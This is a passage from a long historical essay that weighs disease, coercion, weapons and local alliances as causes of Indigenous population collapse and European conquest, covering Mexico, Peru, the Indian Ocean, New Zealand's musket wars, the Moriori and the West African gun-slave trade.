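If germs alone had caused the collapse, populations should have fallen soon after the first Europeans passed through. In *Native American depopulation, reforestation, and fire regimes in the Southwest United States* (2016), the archaeologist Matthew Liebmann and colleagues tested this in the Jemez Province of New Mexico. Spanish soldiers reached the area in 1541, but Franciscans didn't build missions there until the 1620s. The team measured the ruins of 18 villages with lidar, which maps the shape of the ground with laser pulses. They used a new formula to estimate the number of residents from the size of the ruins, and tree rings in old wood to work out when people had left each village.

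The population fell by 87 per cent, but not until nearly a century after first contact. The forest's fire history partly supports this timing, because widespread ground fires became more frequent from about 1640, once few people were left to clear wood and brush. Liebmann told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that the team had expected a large decline but was surprised by the timing. California may have followed a similar pattern. Spanish ships explored its coast in 1542, but *Socioecological transitions trigger fire regime shifts and modulate fire–climate interactions*, a study of past fires, places depopulation after the founding of missions in about 1775.

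The Jemez evidence counts against the idea that epidemics always spread ahead of the colonists. It doesn't show that coercion, rather than disease, killed the Jemez, because the missions also brought daily contact, which could spread disease. A summary from SMU, the university of one of the researchers, attributes the deaths to a mixture of epidemics, violence and famine. Slavery was also a factor in New Mexico. When the Pueblo peoples rose against the Spaniards in 1680, one of their leaders negotiated with the governor, and according to The Common Reader the main demand was the release of all Indigenous slaves.

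Some of the decline in the Southwest also began before Europeans arrived. Robinson, Bocinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Dendrochronological dates confirm a Late Prehistoric population decline in the American Southwest*, used 15,077 tree-ring dates and 1,531 radiocarbon dates as a rough index of how many people were building houses and lighting fires. Both series decline between 1300 and 1600. For the Northern Rio Grande, which includes the Jemez area, the evidence conflicts. The dated wood and charcoal point to a decline after about 1250, but estimates from houses and pottery put the peak between 1300 and 1400. Thousands of immigrants putting up many new buildings at once may explain the difference.

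The same was true of much of the continent. A 2025 study of radiocarbon dates found that North America's population peaked around 1150, according to DRI's *New Study Traces Indigenous Population Shifts in North America Before Europeans*, a summary from a co-author's institute. Drought, disease, emigration and war probably caused the decline that followed. The population recovered briefly around 1500, then fell sharply once Europeans arrived. Archaeology's *Making History* puts the loss before contact at 30 per cent or more. Measuring the colonial collapse from the medieval peak therefore blames Europeans for deaths they did not cause. The Jemez figure is less open to this error, because the tree rings date the emptying of particular villages.

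### *Beyond Germs* and the case for disease

*Beyond Germs* (2016), a collection edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, makes the broader case for North America. Its contributors accept that imported diseases killed a great many people but think scholars have exaggerated the diseases' share of the population loss. In their view, war, enslavement and the seizure of land helped start epidemics, made them deadlier and prevented recovery.

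Origins' *Early American Contagions* gives two examples of disease accompanying forced labour and removal. In Spanish Florida, friars moved families into compact mission settlements and demanded food and labour. Skeletons show that people there ate more maize and less meat, and that contagious disease increased at the same time. In 1838 the United States army drove the Cherokee from their land in the south-east. They waited in camps full of fever and dysentery and then walked hundreds of miles west, and a quarter of them died. The Cherokee had lived with European diseases for three centuries by then, so this was not a virgin-soil epidemic. Most of the dead presumably died of infections, but they were in the camps only because the government had forced them from their homes.

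The case for disease is strongest in Mexico, where about 20,000 Europeans lived among 3.3 million Indigenous people in 1570. Livi Bacci himself calculates that feeding the Europeans took less than 4 per cent of the food. Mexican farmers, unlike the Taíno, were also used to producing a surplus and paying tribute. Demands of that size could ruin particular districts but can hardly explain the loss of most of the population. Livi Bacci accepts that disease was the main cause in much of the Americas.

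Contemporaries also described the Mexican epidemics, whereas nobody described an epidemic on Hispaniola before 1518. The historian Francis Brooks argued in 1993 that the smallpox epidemic of 1520 was mild and caused no catastrophe. Because this is the best-documented virgin-soil epidemic, his argument, if correct, would cast doubt on the whole virgin-soil theory. Robert McCaa replied two years later in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe in the Conquest*, and Cook considers the reply decisive. Nahua accounts from the time describe bodies covered in pustules and people who starved because nobody was well enough to look after them.

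Livi Bacci also calculated how far smallpox alone could reduce a population. In the calculation, smallpox infects all 1,000 people in a district and kills half. It returns every ten years, infects only the children born since the last outbreak, and kills half of them. Between outbreaks, births just balance other deaths. After six epidemics, about 200 people are left. If the disease instead kills 30 per cent of those infected, 415 are left. Smallpox alone could therefore remove 60 to 80 per cent of a population in fifty years, and measles and typhus could account for much of the rest. These are harsh assumptions, since an epidemic rarely reaches every village and the most vulnerable people die first. Still, the calculation shows that disease could have caused most of the population loss in places where the epidemics are on record.

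### How small losses add up

Jones's point that small yearly losses can nearly empty a region within a century is simple compound arithmetic. If a population loses a fraction *d* of its people every year, the share left after *t* years is

(1 − d)^t

A population that shrinks by 2 per cent a year loses 87 per cent of its people in a century, and one that shrinks by 3 per cent a year loses 95 per cent. The Jemez collapse was faster, but if it was spread over the sixty years before the revolt of 1680, it required an average loss of only 3.3 per cent a year.

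Small changes in birth and death rates can produce such a decline. If hunger and overwork raise a society's deaths from 40 to 50 a year for every 1,000 people, and broken marriages and absent husbands reduce births from 40 to 30, the population shrinks by 2 per cent a year. A village of 200 would lose only four people in the first year, but after a century it would have about 27 inhabitants.

Slow losses also determine how much harm a plague does in the long run. If an epidemic kills half of a population, a century later the population will be about a third larger than it was before the epidemic if the survivors increase by 1 per cent a year, but 18 per cent of its original size if they decrease by 1 per cent a year. The Guaraní of Paraguay increased for long periods despite repeated epidemics, so recovery was possible where people could marry, farm and raise children.

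### Why disease has no fixed share

Historians often ask what share of the deaths was due to disease. The question has no single answer, because the share depends on the order in which the causes act. In the example of the shrinking population, the epidemic removes 50 of every 100 people and the slow decline then removes another 32. If the epidemic strikes at the end of the century instead, the slow decline removes 63 people and the epidemic 18. Both causes are as strong as before and 18 people still survive, but the share due to disease falls from three fifths to less than a quarter.

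Dividing deaths between causes is even harder when one cause strengthens another. For example, measles might kill 20 per cent of a well-fed population, forced labour might kill 10 per cent of a healthy one, and the two together might kill 50 per cent because exhaustion makes measles deadlier. Without measles, the death rate would fall from 50 per cent to 10, so measles seems responsible for 80 per cent of the deaths. Without forced labour, the rate would fall from 50 per cent to 20, so forced labour seems responsible for 60 per cent. These shares add up to 140 per cent because deaths that required both causes are counted twice.

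Modern health statistics have the same problem. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* criticises the Global Burden of Disease, a large project that assigns each death to one cause, for making the causes look independent. Removing one cause seldom saves exactly the number of lives attributed to it, as it would if the causes were independent.

It is more useful to ask how many people would have lived if one thing had been different. On Hispaniola, ending forced mining would probably have saved most of those who died between 1502 and 1518. In Mexico, milder rule would have saved many people, but smallpox and other infections would still have killed a large share of the population.

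### When colonists wanted labour and when they wanted land

The kind of coercion depended largely on what the stronger party wanted. In *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), the Australian historian Patrick Wolfe argued that colonists who wanted labour had a reason to keep local people, or another captive workforce, alive. Settlers who wanted land did not, because the people living on it were in the way. Wolfe illustrated this with the way Americans classified descent. Slaveholders gained a worker with every child born to an enslaved woman, so any African ancestry was enough to make someone Black. Native Americans had claims to land, so officials tended not to count people of mixed ancestry as members of the tribe.

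Columbus looked for labour from the start. Reséndez told the interviewer Robin Lindley that he was also a merchant, and that about ten years before his first Atlantic crossing he had visited a Portuguese fort in West Africa where traders dealt in gold and slaves. But the colonists' need for workers did little to protect the Taíno, because a master has a reason to keep workers alive only if he expects to keep them and can't easily replace them. The Crown redistributed the Taíno from time to time, so a colonist who expected to lose his workers had a strong incentive to get as much gold out of them as he could first. The colonists also raided other islands for replacements, and when smallpox struck, the friars who governed Hispaniola asked the king for permission to import enslaved Africans.

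California after 1846 shows what could happen when settlers mainly wanted land. The United States seized California from Mexico that year, and gold, discovered in 1848, drew tens of thousands of miners, followed by farmers and ranchers. In 1851 the first governor, Peter Burnett, told the legislature to expect a war of extermination that would continue until the Indians were extinct. The state paid for militia campaigns, and Congress later reimbursed much of the cost. In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley estimates that the Indigenous population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870, an average of 6.5 per cent a year. He counts between 9,492 and 16,094 killings by non-Indigenous people from 1846 to 1873.

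Those killings amount to about 8 to 13 per cent of the loss. Madley's total is probably too low, since nobody had much reason to report a massacre in a remote valley, but most people clearly died in other ways. Many starved or fell ill after miners and ranchers drove them from their rivers and oak groves, often because they feared being killed if they went back. The killings therefore caused further deaths that can't be counted from reports of bodies. Californians also wanted workers, and a state law of 1850 let employers hold Indigenous children as unpaid servants until adulthood. Kidnappers supplied the children, sometimes after killing their parents.

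## Did better weapons and organisation decide the conquests?

Colonists could force people into mines or off their land only if they had already defeated them or could credibly threaten to. The Spaniards who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires numbered in the hundreds, while each empire had millions of subjects. Many historians now give more weight to the Indigenous armies that fought beside the Spaniards than to the traditional explanation of steel, horses and guns. If weapons and organisation were enough on their own, any people facing a gap of that size was in mortal danger. If conquest also required allies, an epidemic or a captured ruler, the danger depended heavily on conditions on the weaker side.

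### Cortés in Mexico, 1519–21

Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards and marched inland with fifteen horses. In September he entered Tlaxcala, a state that had held off the Aztecs for decades, and its people fought him. *Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003) uses his letters to explain why they stopped. Cortés burned more than ten villages, one with over 3,000 houses by his own count, and his long-range weapons kept the Tlaxcalans from doing the same to his camp. They made peace and joined him. According to *Native conquistadors* (Carballo, 2021), their contribution included tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food and a safe place to retreat to.

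In November the emperor Moctezuma let the Spaniards into his capital, Tenochtitlan. Townsend thinks he had little choice, because he knew by then that they won battles in the open, and if his army failed to win quickly outside its own capital, the subject towns would revolt. Cortés claimed that he soon took Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for months. Townsend doubts this, because one of Cortés's captains described the Spaniards as hardly daring to leave their quarters. She dates the arrest to about April 1520. The arrest protected the Spaniards only briefly. After they massacred dancers at a religious festival, the city rose against them. Between 400 and 600 Spaniards and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans died as they fled along the causeways that joined the island city to the shore.

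The survivors recovered in Tlaxcala. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan late that year and killed Moctezuma's successor, but it also killed many of Cortés's allies. Meanwhile, ten ships brought the Spaniards more men, horses and powder. In April 1521 Cortés counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and some 700 foot soldiers. Hoffman (2015), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, estimates that about 75,000 Indigenous troops fought on Cortés's side, or 83 for every Spaniard.

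The most useful new weapon was a fleet of thirteen brigantines, small galleys armed with cannon. Cortés had them built about fifty miles away, and his allies carried the pieces to the lake. The brigantines sank Aztec canoes, cut off the city's food and shelled its buildings. The allies fought on land and in canoes, and cut gaps in the causeways to let the ships through, but the siege still took three months.

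### Pizarro in Peru, from 1532

An epidemic killed the Inca ruler in the 1520s, and two of his sons then fought a civil war. Many historians identify the disease as smallpox, though Hoffman, following Livi Bacci, doubts that smallpox had spread so far by then. One son, Atahualpa, won the war in 1532, just as Pizarro arrived with 168 men and no local allies.

Time's *Guns, Germs and Steel by Jared Diamond* (2011) gives the odds against Pizarro as 476 to one. That figure counts Atahualpa's whole army of about 80,000 men, most of whom were camped outside Cajamarca and took no part in the fight. Pizarro's men hid around the town square and ambushed Atahualpa when he came to meet them with 5,000 to 6,000 guards and attendants, many of them unarmed. In the fight itself, the Spaniards were outnumbered by thirty or more to one. They captured Atahualpa within minutes.

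Guns played little part in Pizarro's conquest of the Incas. According to PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*, he had only a dozen, and they were slow to load. Steel swords and lances cut through quilted armour, while Inca clubs seldom killed a man in a steel helmet. About sixty of the Spaniards were on horseback, and Inca foot soldiers, who had never faced cavalry, scattered before them. Experience also helped the Spaniards. More than half of them had probably fought Indigenous armies before, and Pizarro seized the Inca ruler, Atahualpa, as Cortés had seized the ruler in Mexico. Atahualpa apparently knew nothing of what had happened there.

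Hostage-taking mattered far more in Peru than in Mexico. For eight months Atahualpa gave orders on the Spaniards' behalf while his subjects collected a ransom of 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold. Pizarro then executed him. By then the Spaniards had also found allies, because the civil war had left many people hating Atahualpa's generals. Thousands of them marched with Pizarro to the Inca capital, Cuzco, in late 1533.

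In 1536 an Inca army of more than 100,000 besieged 190 Spaniards in Cuzco for most of a year but failed to take the city. Hoffman presents the defence as a triumph over impossible odds, but concedes in a footnote that the defenders had Indigenous help. The Incas were also learning from the Spanish. Dyck (2024) notes in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of recent histories, that they captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. An independent Inca state survived in the mountains at Vilcabamba until 1572.

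### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, 1509–15

Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's possessions in Asia from 1509 to 1515, faced opponents who had steel swords, firearms and the same diseases as the Portuguese. He took the Indian port of Goa in 1510, lost it within months, and retook it in November with about 1,700 Portuguese. Timoji, a local privateer, had urged him to attack and supplied men. In 1511 Albuquerque captured Malacca, which controlled the strait between India and China. Hoffman says the defenders outnumbered the Portuguese nearly twenty to one, but the usual figures, 1,500 Portuguese and 800 auxiliaries against 20,000 defenders, imply about nine to one. Albuquerque failed at Aden in 1513 and took Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515.

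All of these were attacks from the sea. De Jesus (2021), in *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*, finds that the Portuguese had a real lead on water and a much smaller lead on land, which faded from the 1520s. Their best land performance was near Goa in 1512. Ships' guns had failed against a fort held by the Sultan of Bijapur's troops, so Albuquerque sent in trained formations of pikemen and gunners, a method his army had learned from veterans of the wars in Italy, and the garrison surrendered. In 1547 a later governor landed 1,800 men in Gujarat and chased a retreating army of about 5,000, but turned back when he realised that the Gujaratis were luring him away from his boats.

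Asian states soon copied or bought Portuguese weapons. A Chinese fleet defeated a Portuguese one in 1522, and in 1546 an official counted more than 130 cannon bearing the Portuguese royal arms in the kingdoms around Cochin. Some famous Portuguese victories were also less lopsided than chroniclers claimed. They wrote that about a hundred Portuguese had held Cochin against 80,000 men in 1504. De Jesus estimates that there were at most 5,000 attackers, and the 130 or so Portuguese fought alongside the ruler of Cochin's army.

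Albuquerque conquered ports from which the Portuguese could tax and raid shipping. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, remark that 168 men with 67 horses could never have destroyed the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of northern India later in the sixteenth century. They argue that only the artillery fortress was an advantage everywhere. The fortress at Malacca held out in 1568 against attackers who outnumbered its defenders ten to one, but such forts depended on relief by sea.

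| Factor | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and organisation | Steel, horses, brigantines | Steel and horses, few guns | Armed ships, forts, drilled infantry |
| Local allies | About 75,000 in the last siege | None at Cajamarca, thousands later | Timoji at Goa, the ruler of Cochin |
| Hostage-taking | Brief protection | Decisive | Minor |
| Divisions | Old enemies and resentful subjects | Civil war just over | Rival states and merchants |
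| Disease | Smallpox on both sides | Earlier epidemic, cause disputed | No advantage |
| Earlier experience | Caribbean conquests | Many veterans, the example of Mexico | Veterans of the Italian wars |
| Result | Empire overthrown | Empire overthrown | Ports and sea routes |

### Diamond, Hoffman, Restall and Sharman

Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* is mainly about why only one side had steel and horses. Eurasia had more wild plants and animals that people could easily domesticate, and crops spread readily along its east–west axis. Farming therefore started earlier there, and cities, metalworking and crowd diseases followed. This explains well why the Incas had clubs rather than steel, without assuming any difference in intelligence. Hoffman objects that the Chinese, Ottomans and Indians had the same head start, so Diamond's argument can't explain why it was Europeans who crossed the oceans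 to conquer, or how the Portuguese got a foothold in Asia.

Hoffman's own answer is that European rulers were in what economists call a tournament, a contest in which the chance of a prize drives everyone to enormous effort. They fought one another constantly for territory and glory, could raise heavy taxes to do it, and learned from each war how to use gunpowder better. In the 1780s France spent over 7 per cent of its national income on war and Britain 12 per cent, well over twice China's share. War alone was not enough to produce new weapons and tactics, since India was constantly at war in the 18th century but got most of its innovations from Europe.

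His most striking evidence is that Europeans controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800, when industrialisation had barely begun. But this figure is a poor measure of military strength, because it includes Europe itself and former colonies. Most of the remaining land was in the Americas and Siberia, where Europeans faced no large armies with guns.

Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) emphasises the Spaniards' Indigenous allies, who vastly outnumbered them and did most of the fighting. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of the book, Restall sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war between Indigenous peoples. Hoffman replies that the allies' decision to join Cortés shows that technology mattered. They couldn't take Tenochtitlan by themselves, and they joined him because his weapons could open gaps in the Aztec lines for their warriors to pour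 through. Townsend agrees, and adds that the supply ships mattered more than any weapon because they could bring reinforcements indefinitely.

The allies' behaviour during the siege fits this account. Many left after the Aztecs captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards. In Cortés's telling, they returned once another ship had brought powder and crossbows. The more common story is that they returned when the victory Aztec priests had promised within eight days didn't come. Either way, the allies wanted to be on the winning side. But Hoffman's reply shows only that the Spaniards were worth joining. Without Tlaxcala, the survivors of 1520 would almost certainly have starved or died fighting. The conquest depended on both the Spaniards and their allies, so it makes little sense to ask which contributed more.

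In *Empires of the weak*, Sharman (2019) denies that Europeans had any general military superiority before the 19th century. He attributes their expansion to disease in the Americas, their deference to strong Asian and African states, and their control of seas that land-based rulers cared little about. His article *Myths of military revolution* adds that the expeditions had none of the features historians associate with Europe's new armies, and that local allies explain much of the expeditions' success.

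Sharman is largely right about Asia before about 1750. Historians disagree less about the Americas than it seems. Parker, who did most to popularise the idea of a European "military revolution", agrees with Subrahmanyam that the Spaniards in Mexico and Peru didn't particularly need it. Their steel and horses were old technology in Europe but still gave them a huge advantage over obsidian blades and cotton armour. India after 1757 is harder for Sharman to explain. In *Power over Peoples*, Headrick (2010) attributes the British conquest there to tactics and organisation rather than better weapons. Most of the East India Company's soldiers were Indians. The Company drilled them in the European manner and, unlike many of its rivals, usually paid them on time.

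### Peoples who held out

Steel and horses were not always enough for the Spaniards to conquer peoples in the Americas who lacked them. In Chile, the weapons and methods that had worked in Mexico and Peru failed, according to Princeton University Press, Headrick's publisher. The Mapuche of southern Chile took up horses, drove the Spaniards out of every town south of the Biobío River around 1600, and stayed independent until the 1880s. Nomadic peoples of the North American plains also adopted horses and guns and fought on into the 19th century.

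These societies were poorer and smaller than the Aztec and Inca empires, yet they proved much harder to conquer. They had no single ruler whose capture could paralyse them, no capital to besiege and no tax system for a conqueror to take over. In the 1570s only about 150,000 people of Spanish descent lived among 8 to 10 million Indigenous people in Spanish America. The settlers could live off tribute and forced labour because the old empires had already organised both. The Mapuche also had decades to learn how the Spaniards fought, while Atahualpa was captured in a single afternoon.

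In tropical Africa, disease protected the local people. Malaria and other fevers killed Europeans so quickly that, in Headrick's account, they kept Europeans out of the continent's interior for four centuries. African armies were formidable as well, and the Portuguese fought the kingdom of Ndongo, in what is now Angola, for generations. In the early 19th century, European methods seemed to be reaching their limits elsewhere too. An Afghan uprising destroyed a British army in 1842, and the French conquest of Algeria was slow and very expensive.

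### Quinine, steamboats and repeating guns

The Industrial Revolution and 19th-century medicine changed this. Steamboats could carry guns and troops upriver to places sailing ships couldn't reach. But they were of limited use in Africa while their crews kept dying. In 1841 a British steamboat expedition up the Niger lost about a third of its Europeans, mostly to fever. In 1854 the crew of another steamer took quinine every day to prevent malaria, and all of them survived nearly four months on the river. Europeans could now keep soldiers and officials in the interior, though many still fell ill.

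Firearms improved later and even faster. In the 1830s the British army still used a musket much like the one it had carried at the Battle of Blenheim in 1704, according to *Imperialism and War Technology*. Soldiers loaded it from the muzzle, usually standing up, and it was inaccurate beyond about a hundred yards. Breech-loading rifles, which spread from the 1860s, were much quicker to reload, and a soldier could hit a target almost half a mile away in any weather, according to CCCOnline's *Technology*. The Maxim gun of the 1880s reloaded itself and fired hundreds of rounds a minute.

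At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an army under British command killed about 10,000 Sudanese and lost fewer than fifty men. No 16th-century victory over an opponent that expected a battle was as one-sided. Yet about two thirds of the British-led army were Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers. European governments conquered most of the African interior in about thirty years because the new tools made expeditions both effective and cheap, and much of the saving came from recruiting African soldiers. By 1914, Europeans controlled or had once controlled 84 per cent of the world's land.

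This lead didn't last either. Headrick points out that after 1945, France, the Soviet Union and the United States controlled the air against much weaker opponents but still lost to them on the ground.

### How large a gap was enough

A moderate gap in capability could be enough to win a battle. Spaniards with steel and horses beat far larger forces that had clubs and cotton armour, especially on open ground or when they attacked by surprise. They could lose that advantage on causeways and in narrow passes. Where their opponents also had steel and guns, as in India, the Portuguese could win mainly within reach of their ships.

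Before the 19th century, a few hundred or a few thousand Europeans could not rule a large population through better weapons alone. They also needed local soldiers, local tax collectors and a government they could take over from the top. Europeans were much less likely to lose battles once they had the industrial weapons of the late 19th century, but they still needed local troops.

The newcomers therefore got most of what they lacked from divisions among their opponents. Ordinary divisions could be enough. Hoffman notes that every state of the time had them, including Spain's new colonies, where rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541. A united Mexico could probably have destroyed Cortés's force in 1519 or 1520. It might not have stayed free for long, because more ships would have come, but the Mapuche show how much a people could do with extra time.

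Tlaxcala had good reason to side with the Spanish. It had a powerful enemy next door, and the Spanish were burning its villages, so an alliance with them removed both dangers. But its leaders misjudged what would come afterwards. Carballo explains that a victorious city in central Mexico usually took tribute and left the defeated to run their own affairs. The Tlaxcalans therefore had no reason to expect a conqueror that would try to control their politics and religion directly. They spent the rest of the century petitioning Spain for the right to govern themselves, and sent warriors to help it conquer other peoples as far away as Central America.

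## Can new tools and weapons harm a society that takes them up freely?

Thousands of Māori died in wars fought with European muskets before any European power governed New Zealand. Māori chiefs had chosen to buy the guns, mostly with potatoes, pigs and flax. Until 1840 there was a large capability gap between Māori and Europeans but no conquest, no colonial government and few settlers, so the effects of the gap itself are easier to see here than in most cases. New diseases had also arrived, which makes those effects harder to isolate.

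### Muskets and potatoes in New Zealand

In about 1807 the northern New Zealand tribe Ngāpuhi took some muskets into battle against Ngāti Whātua, who ambushed and beat them with traditional weapons. According to Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia, the guns on sale were often old and unreliable, and in 1820 one musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs. Ngāpuhi bought them anyway, and from 1818 their war parties raided across the North Island. In 1821 their leader Hongi Hika acquired 300 muskets and led armies against tribes that had few or none. Ngāpuhi then made their captives produce goods to trade for more muskets, according to *War, migration, and change* by Te Papa, the national museum.

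Potatoes, another European import, made longer wars possible. Custom required men to grow kūmara (sweet potato), which kept them at home for part of the year. Women and slaves could grow potatoes, which also yielded more food per hectare. According to Te Ara, potatoes freed men to fight, fed war parties on long marches and left a surplus to trade for guns.

The historians Angela Ballara and James Belich think potatoes contributed more to the killing than muskets did, according to NZHistory, a government history website. Ballara also argues that the wars would have happened without muskets, because they were often about old grievances that custom required people to settle. She is probably right about some early campaigns, since Ngāpuhi had a defeat to avenge. But she accepts that muskets made the fighting more destructive. And if potatoes caused much of the harm, it still came from something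 Māori had adopted freely.

### Why no tribe could refuse

In theory, a tribe could have kept its potatoes and done without guns, but few did. The table shows why by scoring every combination of choices for two neighbouring tribes, with the tribe's own score first and its neighbour's second. The scores are illustrative, and only their ranking matters.

| | Neighbour buys no muskets | Neighbour buys muskets |
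|---|---|---|
| Tribe buys no muskets | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Tribe buys muskets | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its neighbour has no muskets, a tribe that buys them can take land and captives, and scores 4 instead of 3. If the neighbour does have muskets, buying them can save the tribe from slavery or exile, and it scores 1 instead of 0. Buying is better in both cases, so both tribes buy, even if no trader threatens them. Each then scores 1, when each would have scored 3 if neither had bought. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

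The table leaves out a lot. Tribes had always fought one another, so the score of 3 stands for wars with clubs, not peace. These wars were often ritualised and killed relatively few people. Neighbours also dealt with each other year after year, and two sides in that position can sometimes keep an agreement because each can punish the other for breaking it. But an agreement not to buy muskets would have needed dozens of tribes, many of them old enemies, to watch every bay where a ship could anchor.

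The arms race ended. Once a tribe had enough guns, it could go back to growing food for itself, although it still needed powder and lead. Māori also redesigned their fortified villages, with an outer fence to slow a charge and a trench behind the inner fence for defenders to fire from. By about 1830 almost every tribe had muskets, easy victories had become rare, and uneasy truces followed. The dilemma was therefore most dangerous while some tribes had many guns and others had none.

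### How much of the population loss was due to war

Keane estimates in *Musket wars* that as many as 20,000 people died in the fighting or because of it. By comparison, New Zealand lost about 18,000 people in the First World War, when its population was more than ten times as large.

The demographer Ian Pool nevertheless thinks people overrate the wars as a cause of death. In Te Ara's *Death rates and life expectancy*, he estimates that about 120,000 people died of illness and other ordinary causes between 1810 and 1840, and that war killed perhaps 700 more a year. In Te Ara's *Taupori Māori*, he and Tahu Kukutai include the war deaths in the 120,000. By either count, war caused roughly one death in six.

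This comparison understates the wars' effect, because most of those 120,000 people would have died within the thirty years anyway. Pool puts Māori life expectancy before contact at about 30 years, which implies that about one person in thirty died each year, or 3,000 in a population of 90,000. The actual number was between 4,000 and 4,700 a year, depending on which total is right. War therefore caused 700 of the 1,000 to 1,700 extra deaths a year, or 40 to 70 per cent. The calculation is rough, since a life expectancy of 28 would add about 200 ordinary deaths a year, but it suggests that the wars caused far more than one sixth of the damage.

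The same trade also saved lives. Pool and Kukutai believe that potatoes and pigs reduced malnutrition and so made people less vulnerable to infection. The following estimates of the Māori population come from Pool and Kukutai for the years up to 1858, and from Pool for 1896, when the population was at its lowest.

| Year | Māori population | Average yearly fall since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
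| 1769 | About 100,000 | |
| 1840 | 70,000 to 90,000 | 0.1 to 0.5 per cent |
| 1858 | About 60,000 | 0.9 to 2.2 per cent |
| 1896 | About 42,000 | 0.9 per cent |

The decline was clearly faster after 1840, when Britain annexed the country under the Treaty of Waitangi and settlers began to arrive in large numbers. They brought epidemics, including one of measles in 1854 that may have killed 7 per cent of Māori. They also wanted land. The government bought some and confiscated more after the wars of the 1860s, and the Native Land Court helped transfer still more. Many Māori ended up in crowded, unhealthy housing with less access to their traditional foods. In the 1890s half of all Māori girls died before the age of seven, compared with about 15 per cent of settlers' girls.

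The population therefore fell by 10 to 30 per cent over 71 years of a large capability gap without conquest, and by a further 40 to 53 per cent over 56 years of colonial rule. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of British rule, because annexation, mass settlement, new epidemics and the loss of land all came within a few decades, and settlers might have arrived in large numbers without annexation. The population was already shrinking quickly before the confiscations of the 1860s, so the diseases that came with the settlers probably caused much of the early decline. The figures before 1840 also combine the effects of war and disease.

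### The Moriori

The Musket Wars also ruined a people who had taken no part in the arms race. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, had a centuries-old law against killing, which they attributed to their ancestor Nunuku. In the 1820s and early 1830s, armies from Waikato attacked Taranaki, on the west coast of the North Island, and drove some of its people south. Two tribes originally from Taranaki, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, then heard that the Chathams were attractive and the Moriori would offer little resistance. In late 1835 about 900 of them sailed there on a British ship.

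The newcomers arrived in poor condition, and the Moriori nursed them back to health. When the newcomers began to take the land, about 1,000 Moriori men met to decide what to do. According to Te Ara, the younger ones argued that they outnumbered the invaders two to one, but the elders insisted that Nunuku's law was a covenant with their gods. The invaders killed about 300 people, a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. They also forbade Moriori to marry or have children, according to Moriori and the Crown's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020). Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863. Some died of introduced diseases and others of what their relatives called *kongenge*, or despair. In 1862 only 101 Moriori were left.

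Britain annexed the Chatham Islands in 1842, six years after its representative in New Zealand warned that the Moriori faced extermination or enslavement. It sent no official there until the 1850s, and slavery lasted until 1863. In 1870 the Native Land Court awarded more than 97 per cent of the land to Māori, because it gave particular weight to conquests made before 1840. The Moriori trust now has 872 registered adult members, according to Te Tari Whakatau, the government office for Treaty of Waitangi settlements.

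The Moriori were coerced. Muskets mattered little on the islands, since the Moriori did not fight. But the musket wars had driven the invaders from their homes, and a European ship carried them to the islands. Trade that both partners enter freely can therefore do the most harm to people who have no part in it.

### Guns and slaves in West Africa

In West Africa, rulers and merchants often traded enslaved people for guns. Slave traders began bringing in large numbers of firearms in the late 17th century, when the flintlock musket replaced an older type that worked badly in the tropics. Historians disagree about the totals, but by one estimate imports rose from 20,000 guns a year in the 1680s to 200,000 in the 1780s. In the second half of the 18th century, the British also sent 47 million pounds of gunpowder, according to the Economic History Society's *The British gunpowder industry and Atlantic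 slavery, c.1701-1807*.

The economists Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn argued in 1974 that this trade created a prisoner's dilemma, which they summed up as "raid or be raided". A state without muskets could not defend itself. To buy muskets it needed something to export, and the Europeans mainly wanted slaves. So it raided its neighbours, who then needed muskets too. Historians call the result a gun-slave cycle. In 1794, for example, the leaders of Futa Jallon, an inland state in what is now Guinea, were ready to sell large numbers of slaves for muskets to protect themselves, because they had few guns and their neighbours nearer the coast had many.

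Other historians think the theory is too simple. John Thornton argues that African states bought more guns because they were building larger armies for reasons of their own. In his view, the captives they sold were a by-product of wars that would have happened anyway. People also used guns for hunting, for self-defence and at funerals. Gun purchases and slave sales could therefore have risen together without either causing the other.

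Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, tried to settle the matter with yearly figures for 1699 to 1807. He used gunpowder because the customs records did not list guns separately, and because powder spoils quickly in the tropics, so a year's imports are a fair guide to how much shooting people could do. If powder was only a means of payment, extra shipments should go with extra slaves in the same year. If people also used it to capture slaves, exports should still be higher a year later, because raids and marches to the coast take time. The central part of his model is roughly

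Δs = α × g + effects of earlier changes + chance

where Δs is the proportional change in slave exports and g is how far the previous year's gunpowder imports stood above their normal long-run level.

Whatley estimated that when gunpowder was 10 per cent above normal, slave exports rose by about 1.2 per cent the next year. This is weak evidence, since chance would produce an effect at least that large about one time in five. British powder could also help to capture people whom the French or Portuguese then bought, so Whatley adjusted for Britain's share of the trade in its main ports. The estimate then rose to 1.5 per cent, and the probability of so large an effect by chance fell to about 5 per cent.

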